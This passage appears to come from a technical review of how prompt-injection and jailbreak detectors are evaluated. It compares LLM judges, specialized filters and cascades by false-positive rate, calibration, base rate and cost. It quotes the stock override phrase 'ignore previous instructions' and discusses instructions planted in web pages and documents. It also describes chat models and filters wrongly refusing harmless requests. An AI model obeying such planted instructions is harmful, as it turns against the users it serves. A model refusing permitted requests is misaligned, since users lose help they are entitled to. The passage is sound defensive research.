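A greater tendency to flag any input could explain the differences between the last three rows, but not the difference between the first two, because naming indirect injection doubled detection and also reduced false alarms. A filter that caught 20% of the injections at a false-positive rate of 1% would do better than the first judge on both measures and worse than the second on both, although both judges use the same model. The analyst prompt has the highest detection rate, but it flagged 91.1% of the benign emails from one collection.

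Stronger models probably vary less across prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy still varied by ten points across the three judge prompts that Waibl and colleagues compared. That is more than the gap between many adjacent entries in a ranking.

The simplest solution is to leave the judge unchanged and adjust the filter's threshold until its false-positive rate matches the judge's. An evaluator can also choose randomly between two judge prompts for each input. Using the second of Fomin's prompts for five inputs in six and the third for the rest would give a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of about 27% (calculated from the table). Few companies would run a security product that way, but it lets the evaluator compare the judge with a filter at a false-positive rate that neither prompt produces alone.

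### Stated probabilities and token probabilities

An evaluator can also ask the judge for a probability instead of a plain verdict. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested this with nine models on three sets of yes-or-no questions, none of them about attacks. The stated probabilities ranked the cases surprisingly well, but each model used only 1 to 13 distinct values per dataset. GPT-4o-mini used four on a test of 300 questions. If a judge gives its highest value to 3% of the benign inputs, the operator cannot get a false-positive rate of 1%, because any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 3%.

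Rescaling four distinct scores doesn't help, because it still leaves only four. Asking ten questions about each input and combining the answers gave most models hundreds of distinct scores, but required ten times as many calls.

The other remedy uses the probabilities from which the model picks its next word. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) defines the score as

p(yes) = P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

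where each P is the model's probability for that word at the point where it gives its verdict. A judge that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure both print "yes", but this score separates them. It also gives a dial to filters that write their verdicts as text. *TWGuard* (2026) does this with the first word of a filter based on Llama Guard, which is either "safe" or "unsafe".

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) notes that a hosted model may not return token probabilities at all, and *Auditing the Judge* had to work around a commercial service that returned only the 20 most likely tokens. Many evaluators who want to test the strongest chat models can therefore use only the probabilities that the models state themselves. *Confidence scores* found that a model's stated score was close to random guessing at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.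 This does not necessarily contradict Sun and colleagues, because separating two classes of input is a different and probably easier task.

### A comparison on 47,611 inputs

*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison that reports both AUROC and detection at a 1% false-positive rate. The eBay team tested both sizes of Prompt Guard 2, GPT-5.5 as a judge, and Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe trained to return reliable probabilities for decisions. The 47,611 test inputs come from four collections and include direct and indirect injections, disguised attacks, and harmless texts that look like attacks. The team prompted GPT-5.5 to give a probability, a verdict and a short reason, using a prompt chosen from three candidates on separate data.

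| System | AUROC | Attacks missed at 0.5 | False-positive rate at 0.5 | Attacks caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 0.897 | 17.1% | 13.0% | 8.4% |
| Jev | 0.871 | 64.9% | 4.8% | 12.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.757 | 93.2% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.714 | 90.8% | 14.3% | 0.9% |

At the default threshold of 0.5, the judge looks far better than the other three, with a detection rate of 83%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, its detection rate drops to 8%, which is below Jev's, and none of the four catches more than one attack in eight. The judge's drop may be partly due to its coarse probabilities. Many of them share a few values near the top of the scale, so there are few strict thresholds to choose from.

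Both Prompt Guards perform worse than the judge at either threshold. Scope explains some of the gap, because most of the attacks are instructions planted in BIPIA's emails, tables and other documents, and Meta had narrowed Prompt Guard 2 to explicit jailbreaking patterns.

The swap between Jev and the judge is less certain than it looks in the table. One percent of the benign inputs is about 56 texts, so each system's threshold depends on its 56 highest-scoring benign texts. Lan and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The attacks and benign inputs also come mostly from different collections. BIPIA supplies 86% of the attacks, and PIDS-Bench supplies 97% of the benign inputs. In about 84% of the pairs behind each AUROC, the attack comes from BIPIA and the benign input from PIDS-Bench (calculated from the published counts). A system could gain or lose a lot on those pairs by reacting to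 the kind of document rather than to the attack.

### Calibration, and what rescaling can't do

Lan and colleagues also asked whether the scores can be trusted as probabilities. In a calibrated system, about 80% of the inputs with scores near 0.8 are attacks. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. It sorts the inputs into bins by score, compares the average score in each bin with the share of attacks there, and averages the gaps:

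ECE = Σ (inputs in bin / all inputs) × |average score in bin − share of attacks in bin|

The larger Prompt Guard had a very high error of 0.821. It gave the attacks it missed an average score of 0.011, in effect rating them 99% likely to be safe.

Temperature scaling is a common fix that moves extreme scores toward 0.5. It converts a score p to log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), divides z by a number T, and converts the result back to a probability. The evaluator chooses the T that best fits a separate set of labeled inputs. With T = 5, for example, a score of 0.01 becomes 0.29 and a score of 0.02 becomes 0.31.

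After scaling, Prompt Guard's calibration error fell to 0.571 and its missed attacks had an average score of 0.287, but it still missed 39,119 attacks, the same number as before. Scaling divides the log-odds of each score by T. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, which stay zero after the division, so no input crosses the 0.5 threshold. Scaling also preserves the order of the scores. If a missed attack scored 0.01 and a harmless email 0.02, the email still scores higher afterward. The operator can catch the attack by lowering the threshold, but this causes as many false alarms as it would have before scaling. To catch the attack without flagging the email, the operator needs a model that scores the attack higher.

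Jev's training for reliable probabilities gave it no clear advantage over the rescaled Prompt Guard. Its calibration error was slightly lower, at 0.541, but it did worse on a measure that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Jev, because the team rescaled Prompt Guard on data like the test data but did not rescale Jev. These figures also depend on the mix of inputs, 88.2% of which are attacks.

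A low overall calibration error can hide large errors on attacks when attacks are the minority of inputs. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested the larger Prompt Guard 2 on 60 harmful instructions planted in documents and 778 clean documents. The model's calibration error was 0.062 on all inputs and 0.907 on the attacks alone. Attacks made up about 7% of the inputs, and 7% of 0.907 is roughly 0.06, so errors on attacks could account for nearly all of the overall error.

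### Sending some inputs to a second model

An operator who wants both the filter's speed and the judge's accuracy can combine the two models in a cascade, where the second model reads only some of the inputs. The two common designs correct different errors.

In one design, the second model checks whatever the first has flagged, and the system blocks an input only if both flag it. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for security testing, explains that if the two models err independently, their rates multiply. A filter that catches 95% of attacks at a 10% false-positive rate, followed by a judge that catches 95% at 5%, would then catch about 90% at 0.5%. The survey warns that independence often fails, for instance when both stages are the same model with different prompts. If the judge wrongly flags the same harmless inputs as the filter, the false-positive rate stays at 10%.

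This two-stage design worked well in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), a study of injections in legal contracts, although both stages were general chat models. A small model, Haiku, read every document, and a frontier model checked the ones it flagged. Haiku alone flagged 80% of a set of harmless control texts, while the cascade flagged none and still caught 90.0% of the attacks. Accepting only the flags to which Haiku assigned 95% confidence was much less effective. That approach still flagged 65% of the control texts, and detection fell to 84.4%.

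A cascade that sends only flagged inputs to a second model can't recover an attack that the first model let through. A design with two thresholds tries to recover some of these attacks. The system allows inputs that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one, and sends those in between to the second model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that the width of this band determines how much extra computing the system needs. In *CT0* (2026), which describes a language model for cybersecurity, inputs that scored from 0.3 to 0.7 went to a slower judge. About 34% of inputs fell in that band, and the cascade caught 94.4% of harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 14.8%. On a smaller sample, the judge alone caught 96.7% at the same false-positive rate.

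Lan and colleagues got a much worse result with this design. They used Jev or one of the Prompt Guards as the first stage and GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, and widened the band until the system missed at most 1% of the attacks. At that width, GPT-5.5 reviewed 91.9% of all inputs with the larger Prompt Guard as the first stage and 92.6% with Jev. The systems also flagged between 40.6% and 45.8% of the benign inputs.

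The band had to be so wide partly because the first-stage models gave the attacks they missed very low scores rather than borderline ones. An attack with a score of 0.01 is scored like a safe input, so the system sends it to the reviewer only after almost everything else.

The false alarms come largely from the reviewer's own threshold. Lan and colleagues wanted the reviewer to miss as few attacks as possible, so they chose a threshold of 0.0527, at which it missed no attacks in its calibration data but flagged 98.6% of the benign inputs. That threshold applies to rescaled scores and corresponds to a stated probability of 0.01 before rescaling (using the published T of 1.591). The reviewer therefore blocked an input unless GPT-5.5 put the chance of an attack below about 1%. A threshold this low can reduce misses to 1%, but blocking every input would also do that.

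A more sensible threshold wouldn't have met the target either. At 0.5, GPT-5.5 missed 17.1% of the attacks, so even a system that sent it every input would have missed that many. The result is good evidence that this judge can't support a 1% miss rate on this mixture without unacceptable trade-offs, but it is weak evidence against cascades in general. Lan and colleagues present the 91.9% as a description of the test data, not as a recommended policy.

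### What matching settles

Matching false-positive rates can reverse the ranking of filters and judges. Biswas set thresholds that allowed 1% false alarms on ordinary user prompts, then applied the same thresholds to documents with planted instructions that hijack the model's task. Biswas scored the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, by its probabilities for "yes" and "no". The last column shows the miss rate with a new threshold that allows 1% false alarms on the documents themselves.

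| System | Attacks missed, old threshold | False-positive rate, old threshold | Attacks missed at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 69.3% | 14.5% | 96.0% |
| Protect AI's injection filter | 69.3% | 39.7% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 80.5% | 0.1% | At most 80.5% |

At an equal false-positive rate, the judge clearly performs better than both filters. With the old thresholds, the filters miss fewer attacks than the judge, but they flag so many clean documents that the comparison means little. Biswas doesn't report the judge's last figure, but it can't be above 80.5%, because allowing more false positives never lowers detection. The judge's AUROC on these documents was 0.909, so its scores still separated attacks from clean text, and the problem was that the threshold was too high. Protect AI's filter had an AUROC of 0.424, which is worse than chance, and changing the threshold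 can't fix that.

Matching false-positive rates can also reverse a lead that a detector holds at its default threshold. In Fomin's comparison, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 71.2% of the jailbreaks and Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5%, but the probe flagged 6.8% of benign prompts and Prompt Guard 2 only 0.4%. When the probe's threshold was raised to match that 0.4% rate, it caught only 20.4% of the jailbreaks. Matching also put Prompt Guard 2 ahead on indirect injections, by 37.3% to 20.5%. Fomin writes in the introduction that the probes lead Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard and the judge on indirect attacks at matched rates, but the paper's results show a lead only over Llama Guard and the judge.

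Comparing two systems at the same false-positive rate shows which one catches more of the tested attacks for the same number of false alarms on the tested benign inputs. It doesn't show which rate to choose, and if the systems' ROC curves cross, the one that does better at 1% may do worse at 5%. The result also depends heavily on which benign inputs the evaluator counts. On the hard benign inputs in *PIDS-Bench* (2026), one fine-tuned filter had a false-positive rate of at least 15.5% at every threshold where it caught at least half of the attacks.

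The evaluator should set the threshold on benign data that is separate from the test data. Otherwise every system has a false-positive rate of exactly 1% by construction, which a customer can't guarantee on future traffic. The separate set also has to be large. *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds for at most 1% on 100 benign queries, and the rates on the remaining queries ranged from 0.34% to 3.67%. Chance alone could explain that spread, because if a threshold flags one of 100 benign queries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%.

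A large set for choosing thresholds won't help if it contains the wrong kind of text. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on Dolly, a curated collection of tidy instructions, and then tried them on real users' messages. MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of those messages, depending on the protected model. With Llama-2, it caught 96.5% of the attacks at the Dolly threshold and 57.0% after the team reset the threshold on real messages. Researchers who claim matched rates should therefore also report each system's actual false-positive rate on the test.

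## How rare attacks change the ranking

When attacks are rare, most of a filter's flags can be wrong even if its false-positive rate is only 1%. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 messages a day, 100 of them attacks. If its filter catches 90% of the attacks and flags 1% of the harmless messages, it flags 90 attacks and 999 harmless messages, so about 11 of every 12 flags are wrong. If 10,000 of the messages were attacks, the same filter would flag 9,000 attacks and 900 harmless messages, and 10 of every 11 flags would be right.

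### Precision from Bayes' rule

Let p be the base rate, T the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. Flagged attacks then make up a share pT of all inputs, and flagged benign inputs make up a share (1 − p)F. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

By Bayes' rule, at least half of a filter's flags are correct only if its false-positive rate F is no higher than pT / (1 − p), where p is the share of inputs that are attacks and T is the share of attacks the filter catches. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, even a filter that catches every attack needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1% or lower to meet this condition. Researchers often compare systems at a rate of 1%, which is ten times higher.

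*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this argument to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. It considers a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. If the program detects every intrusion and wrongly flags 1 harmless record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are true. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, about 2% are. The detection rate matters much less. Lowering it from 100% to 70% only reduces the share of true alarms from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit what such a program can do, and expected its operators to start ignoring it.

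*PIDS-Bench* repeats the calculation for prompt injection filters. Its best filter has an F1 above 0.98 on the main test. When one input in ten is an attack, the filter's precision is 89.3%, and when one in 1,000 is, it drops to 7.0%. (*PIDS-Bench* calls the second ratio realistic, but it is an assumption, not a measurement.)

When attacks become ten times rarer, a filter needs a false-positive rate about ten times lower to keep the same precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defenses against deception with synthetic media, gives an example. A defense that stops 900 of 1,000 attacks and wrongly interferes with 1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks. When only 0.1% are attacks, a defense that stops the same share of them needs a false-positive rate of 0.1% to reach 47.4%.

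### Re-ranking the Singapore test

The test by Le and colleagues contains 159 attacks and 770 benign prompts, a base rate of 17.1%. The table shows how four of their judges and their best specialized filter would score at other base rates. The F1 scores at 50% and 1% and the precision at 0.1% are calculated from counts recovered from the published precision and recall, assuming that each system's detection rate and false-positive rate stay the same at every base rate.

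| System | Attacks caught (of 159) | False alarms (of 770) | F1 at 50% | F1 at 17.1% (published) | F1 at 1% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, judge | 125 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 16.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, judge | 142 | 28 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, judge | 132 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, judge | 138 | 30 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 2.2% |
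| gpt-oss-safeguard, specialized | 117 | 15 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 3.6% |

On the published test, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the judge that GovTech uses in production, beats gpt-oss-safeguard by 0.844 to 0.804. At a base rate of 1% it loses by 0.30 to 0.40. To find where the two change places, write F1 in terms of the base rate:

F1 = 2pT / (p + pT + (1 − p)F)

Then set the scores of the specialized filter (s) and the judge (j) equal and solve for p:

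p / (1 − p) = (TₛFⱼ − TⱼFₛ) / (Tⱼ − Tₛ)

With the counts in the table, the right side is about 0.089, so p is about 8.2%. The judge has the higher F1 above that base rate, and the filter does below it. On a day with 100,000 messages and 100 attacks, the judge would catch 87 attacks and raise about 3,890 false alarms, while the filter would catch 74 and raise about 1,950.

Rare attacks favor systems that seldom raise false alarms, and on this test the best of those is GPT-5.1, a general model rather than a specialized filter. It catches more attacks than gpt-oss-safeguard and raises fewer false alarms. GPT-5-mini raises exactly as many false alarms as gpt-oss-safeguard and catches 15 more attacks, so it has the higher F1 at every base rate. When attacks are very rare, precision is close to p × T/F, so the ranking depends almost entirely on T/F, the ratio of detection rate to false-positive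 rate. That ratio is about 202 for GPT-5.1, 43 for GPT-5-mini, 38 for gpt-oss-safeguard and 22 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

Still, how well the specialized models rank depends on the base rate of attacks. gpt-oss-safeguard ranks eighth of the 12 systems on the published test and would rank third at a base rate of 1%. Le and colleagues emphasize that even their fastest judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had a higher F1 than the best specialized model, but that would not hold at base rates below 13.6%.

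Even first place would change with a slightly higher base rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 would overtake GPT-5.1 at just above 19%, which the test would have reached with 181 attacks instead of 159, if each model's rates had stayed the same. The number of attacks wasn't chosen to match the traffic of Singapore's chatbots, so there is little reason to care which of the two models came first.

The base rate can also influence a system's design. Le and colleagues combined the scores of several judges and searched for the weights and threshold with the highest F1. Their best pair, GPT-5.1 with GPT-5-mini, reached 0.896. But F1 counts a missed attack and a false alarm equally, and one in six prompts in their dataset was an attack. If attacks had been rarer, the highest F1 would probably have required a stricter threshold, and perhaps different judges. *PIDS-Bench* has a worse version of this problem, because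 it tunes its own filters' thresholds for F1 on data in which 51% of inputs are attacks.

The figures for low base rates are rough. GPT-5.1 raised only 3 false alarms, so its true false-positive rate could plausibly be between 0.1% and 1.1%, and its precision at a base rate of 0.1% between 6% and 37%. Harmless texts that look like attacks are also rarer in ordinary traffic than among the hand-picked benign prompts, so all five systems would probably have lower false-positive rates on ordinary traffic, though not necessarily by the same factor.

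### A precision below the base rate

Comparing precision with the base rate is also a quick way to find broken results. If a filter flags a larger share of attacks than of benign inputs, its precision must be above the base rate. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails has a published precision of 7.1% on a test where 17.1% of prompts are attacks. If that figure were right, a flagged prompt would be less likely to be an attack than a prompt picked at random from the test.

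The label swap suggested earlier would explain this, and it would matter more as attacks become rarer. With the labels reversed, Bedrock Guardrails would rank ninth of the 12 systems on the published test. At a base rate of 1%, it would have an F1 of 0.62 and rank second, behind GPT-5.1. Le and colleagues conclude that their judges surpass proprietary products such as Bedrock Guardrails. With the labels reversed, that conclusion would still hold at the test's own base rate, but at 1% most of the judges would score below Bedrock Guardrails. Until someone reruns the test, this row shouldn't count as evidence for or against commercial filters.

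### How many attacks benchmarks contain

The share of attacks, p, differs widely between benchmarks. The right-hand column below shows the F1 of a useless filter that flags everything. This filter has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p).

| Test | Attacks as a share of inputs | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | 17% | 0.29 |
| Liu, τ-bench outputs | 28% | 0.43 |
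| Liu, AgentDojo outputs | 42% | 0.60 |
| BrowseSafe++, by Chen and colleagues | 50% | 0.67 |
| *PIDS-Bench*, main test | 53% | 0.69 |
| Liu, BIPIA | 67% | 0.80 |
| Waibl and colleagues, moderation requests | 79% | 0.88 |
| Lan and colleagues | 88% | 0.94 |

An F1 of 0.80 would be respectable on the first test but worthless on the last. GPT-5.5, the judge with the best overall discrimination in the comparison by Lan and colleagues, would have an F1 of 0.90 at its default threshold (calculated from the published error counts), while blocking every input would score 0.94. Lan and colleagues sensibly don't rank systems by F1.

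Lan and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of prompts that are attacks, so this area does too. A system that assigned scores at random would get about 0.88 on their test. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 gets 0.908, only about 0.03 above random scoring. Lan and colleagues warn that the high values partly reflect the number of attacks.

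Accuracy also depends on the base rate. A filter is more accurate than one that never flags anything only if more than half of its flags are correct. Of the five systems in the Singapore table, only GPT-5.1 would meet this condition at a base rate of 1%.

The detection rate, the false-positive rate, AUROC, and the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate don't depend on how common attacks are, as long as the kinds of attack and benign input stay the same. Waibl and colleagues publish the detection and false-positive rates separately, so the large share of attacks in their moderation test doesn't distort their leaderboard, and readers can put any base rate into the formula.

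Predicting precision when attacks are rare requires a well-measured false-positive rate. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 benign moderation requests, which would imply perfect precision even if only one request in a million were an attack. But a filter with a true false-positive rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 300 requests. If Qwen3Guard's true rate were 1%, only 9% of its flags would be correct at a base rate of 0.1%. A benign set of this size is therefore far too small for predicting precision on traffic with very few attacks, although it is adequate for a test with many.

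BrowseSafe++ reports its headline F1 scores on equal numbers of attacked and clean pages, and the order of the strongest general models changes when attacks are rarer. On HTML, GPT-6 Astra scores 91.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 86.5. Opus 5.5 misses more attacks but flags only 4% of the clean pages, compared with 14% for GPT-6 Astra. Based on the published rates, Opus 5.5 would have the higher F1 at any base rate below about 32%. At a base rate of 1%, F1 would be about 28 for Opus 5.5, 12 for GPT-6 Astra and 59 for Chen and colleagues' trained detector, which flags 1.35% of the clean pages. More than half of the trained detector's flags would still be false alarms. Rare attacks therefore favor the specialized side in this test, whereas in Singapore they mainly favored GPT-5.1.

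### What is known about real base rates

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) provides the most direct measurement for web pages. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and their colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions". They found 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials or news articles about prompt injection. Reviewers confirmed 12,075 matches as real injections, on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million.

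The true figure must be higher, because a phrase search misses injections with unusual wording. The team also counted instructions with no malicious purpose, such as ones meant to keep AI systems from using a site's content. But the figure would have to be off by a factor of thousands to come near the share in any benchmark. At 8 pages per million, if the BrowseSafe++ detector kept its false-positive rate of 1.35%, only about one in 1,700 of its flags would be correct. The detector would probably do better on random pages, because Chen and colleagues built its clean test pages from ones that had already looked suspicious.

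In BrowseSafe++, a vote among models confirmed injections in 5.3% of the collected pages (58,036 of 1,092,957). All the collected pages had already been flagged as suspicious, about 603,000 of them by a classifier, so the 5.3% reflects the precision of that flagging more than how common injections are on the web. Even if every confirmed injection had come from the classifier, its precision would have been no more than about 11%. The paper doesn't report how many pages the agent read in total, so we can't calculate the base rate from its figures.

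For requests to a chat model, the best clue is a flag rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a trial of a newer version of Anthropic's classifiers on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. A flag rate is the sum of the two shares in the precision formula:

flag rate = pT + (1 − p)F

Neither share can exceed the total, so the false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%, roughly 40 times lower than gpt-oss-safeguard's rate on the Singapore prompts. If the system caught at least half of the attacks, attacks made up no more than 0.1% of queries. This bound covers only the kinds of attack that Anthropic's rules describe. The two false-positive rates also come from very different benign inputs. The trial shows that a first warning can be weak evidence of an attack when attacks are rare. The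 first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second, so fewer than one in 100 of those queries ended in a flag.

One might hope to get the base rate itself by solving the same equation:

p = (flag rate − F) / (T − F)

The estimated base rate of attacks is very sensitive to the guard's false-positive rate. Suppose Singapore's guard flagged 5% of real messages. With the rates from the test, including a false-positive rate of 3.9%, the base rate would be 1.3%. If the false-positive rate on real messages were 3%, the base rate would be 2.4%, and if it were 5%, there would be no attacks. To measure the base rate, an operator has to check a large random sample of messages by hand, including ones the guard let through.

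### Attackers and operators can change the base rate

The base rate can also change over time, because attackers decide how often to attack. Google ran the same search for injections on several monthly crawls of the web and found 32% more malicious ones in February 2026 than in November 2025. Most were crude, and some looked like experiments. Google expects more and better attacks as AI agents become more valuable targets and automation makes attacking them cheaper.

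A single campaign can change the base rate much faster than that. An attacker running an automated loop like the one behind the Singapore test's attacks might send 200 attempts in an hour when the chatbot receives 1,000 ordinary messages. Attacks would then make up 17% of the traffic, almost exactly the share in the test. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite would have a higher F1 than gpt-oss-safeguard during that hour and a lower one on a quiet day. If a filter works so well that attackers give up, attacks become rarer and its precision falls, even though the filter is as good as before.

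Attacks are also unevenly distributed. The 9,676 pages that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed were on only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the crawl. An agent that reads mostly encyclopedias and news sites may never encounter an injection, while one that visits an affected host may encounter several in a row. A single average doesn't describe either agent well, which is why *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends calculating precision over a range of plausible base rates, and separately for situations with different base rates.

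Operators can also raise the effective base rate by checking only high-value decisions, according to the same paper. For example, an agent could run its filter before it sends money or shares a file, instead of on every page it opens. If attackers concentrate on those moments, a larger share of the flags will be correct even though the filter hasn't improved. However, attacks with smaller goals, such as planting a product recommendation, will go unchecked.

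## The costs of false alarms, delay and computing

Few operators would weight missed attacks and false alarms equally, as F1 does. A missed attack on a chatbot that gives out library hours may embarrass its operator, while one on an agent with access to a bank account may lose money. An operator who can estimate even roughly what each kind of error costs can compare guards by expected cost instead.

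### Expected cost per input

For each input that a guard checks,

expected cost = p × C_miss × (1 − T) + (1 − p) × C_false × F + running cost

As before, p is the base rate, T the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. C_miss is the average cost of an attack that gets past the guard, and C_false is the cost of one false alarm. The running cost is the computing cost of one check plus the value the operator puts on the user's waiting time.

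If the protected model refuses nine in ten of the attacks that pass the guard, C_miss is a tenth of the loss from a successful attack. The same guard is therefore worth less in front of a robust model than in front of a vulnerable one.

Comparing two guards only requires the ratio of the two prices. Ignoring running cost, a judge (j) that catches more attacks and raises more false alarms than a specialized filter (s) is the better choice if

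C_miss / C_false > ((1 − p) / p) × (Fⱼ − Fₛ) / (Tⱼ − Tₛ)

On the Singapore prompts of Le and colleagues, gpt-oss-safeguard has a T of 0.736 and an F of 0.0195, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as a judge has 0.868 and 0.0390. At the test's own base rate of 17.1%, the judge is worth having if a miss costs more than about 0.7 false alarms, which is nearly always true. At a base rate of 0.1%, a miss has to cost more than about 147 false alarms. (These thresholds and the ones below are calculated from the published precision and recall.)

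Having no guard is also an option. At 0.1%, gpt-oss-safeguard beats no guard only if a miss is more than about 26 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who puts this ratio at 10 should use neither system, but at 50 should use the filter and at 500 the judge. These choices leave out GPT-5.1. It makes fewer errors of both kinds than gpt-oss-safeguard, so the only reason to choose the filter over GPT-5.1 is running cost.

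### Prices hidden in a score

Any score that combines detection and false alarms implies a price for each, whether or not its makers chose one. Mariaccia and colleagues ranked systems by the BELLS score:

score = ¼ × detection rate on jailbreaks + ¼ × detection rate on plain harmful prompts + ½ × (1 − F)

A system loses as much for missing another 1% of the attacks as for flagging another 1% of the benign prompts. In the cost formula, these losses are equal only when p × C_miss = (1 − p) × C_false, which implies that one miss is as bad as (1 − p) / p false alarms. That is one false alarm if half of all inputs are attacks, and 999 if 0.1% are.

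The weights were meant to keep a filter that flags everything from scoring high. Under the formula, such a filter scores 0.5, as does one that flags nothing. (The paper mentions 0.66 for flagging everything, which appears to assume equal weights for the three rates.) Prompt Guard's 0.646 is closer to the 0.5 for flagging nothing than to GPT-4's 0.926.

The table shows the 2025 ranking at a base rate of 0.1% if a miss counts as much as 100 false alarms instead of 999. The weighted error totals are in false alarms per 1,000 inputs, calculated from the published rates and assuming that jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts are equally common.

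| System | Rank by BELLS score | Cost if a miss costs 100 | Rank by that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5 | 39 | 2 |
| LLM Guard | 9 | 60 | 3 |
| Prompt Guard | 11 | 76 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 78 | 5 |
| Grok 2 | 2 | 85 | 6 |
| No guard | – | 100 | – |
| LangKit | 10 | 124 | 7 |
| Lakera Guard | 8 | 129 | 8 |
| Mistral Large | 6 | 130 | 9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4 | 133 | 10 |
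| NeMo | 7 | 206 | 11 |

GPT-4 still ranks first, but LLM Guard and Prompt Guard move ahead of four of the six general models, and five systems do worse than having no guard. The two filters do well here mainly because they rarely flag a plain benign prompt. The gap between Prompt Guard and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also too small to be meaningful with 330 benign prompts. Still, the finding that general models beat every specialized product depends on an unstated assumption about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

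Adding speed to a composite score makes it even harder to see how much weight each measure gets. Waibl and colleagues criticize another benchmark, CircleGuardBench, for combining accuracy, speed and resistance to attacks in one number, because it hides which guard suits a given limit on delay. They report detection, false alarms, delay and price separately, and mark the systems that no other system beats on every measure. This rules out some systems without assigning weights to the measures, but it doesn't show which of the remaining systems is best.

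Lan and colleagues explicitly assign a cost of 1 to a false alarm, 100 to a miss and 0.5 to sending an input to the reviewing model. Their cascade of Prompt Guard and GPT-5.5 costs 1.39 per input at the point where it misses 1% of attacks. In a recalculated breakdown, misses account for 0.88, reviews for 0.46 and false alarms for 0.05. Blocking every input without review would cost only 0.12, because just 11.8% of the test inputs are benign. If only 0.1% of inputs were attacks, blocking everything would cost almost 1 per input and having no guard would cost 0.1. Lan and colleagues call their assigned costs illustrative and warn against applying the results to real deployments.

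### What a false alarm does

C_false depends on what happens after the flag. If the system blocks a message, the user may reword it, give up or call a help line. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed defense for government chatbots, stresses that a wrongful refusal could seriously harm some users, such as elderly citizens and non-native speakers. It estimates that 7.8% of legitimate queries would be refused if every layer of its defense could block a message independently, and calls that unacceptable. The figure comes from estimated rates for each layer, not from a test. In the proposed design, a flag from one layer only raises a score, and some people get a referral instead of a refusal. A referral lowers C_false without making any detector more accurate.

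When a filter drops a tool's output, the damage can be harder to notice. For example, if it drops a bank's confirmation that a password has changed, the agent can't tell whether the change went through, so it may try again or report a failure that never happened. Errors like this add up when a task involves many tool calls.

Human review protects the user from a wrong verdict but takes staff time. If each flag took one minute to review, staff would need 66 hours with the Gemini judge and 34 with gpt-oss-safeguard to cover a day with 100,000 messages and 100 attacks.

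A chat model that wrongly refuses a request can explain its reason, ask what the user meant, or help with part of the request. Someone who asks how phishing works might at least learn how to recognize it, whereas a filter that blocks the question usually returns a fixed message. Wrong refusals may therefore do less harm on average than wrong blocks, but Waibl, Le, Lan and their colleagues count every false alarm as one error in their comparisons, so their rates don't measure this difference.

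### Hard benign inputs

Some benchmarks collect harmless texts that are likely to cause false alarms. NotInject contains harmless prompts with words typical of injections, such as "ignore". It measures over-defense, which is flagging a text because of such words alone. The same team made NotInject and PIGuard, so PIGuard's results on this benchmark deserve less weight than those of other filters. Lan and colleagues included 89 NotInject prompts, but these make up less than 2% of their harmless inputs and barely affect the false-positive rates they report.

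Over-refusal tests for chat models instead measure how often a model declines to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. That question contains nothing an injection filter should flag, and a NotInject prompt that merely contains the word "ignore" gives an assistant little reason to refuse. A 5% false-alarm rate for a filter and a 5% refusal rate for an assistant therefore don't show that the two are equally cautious.

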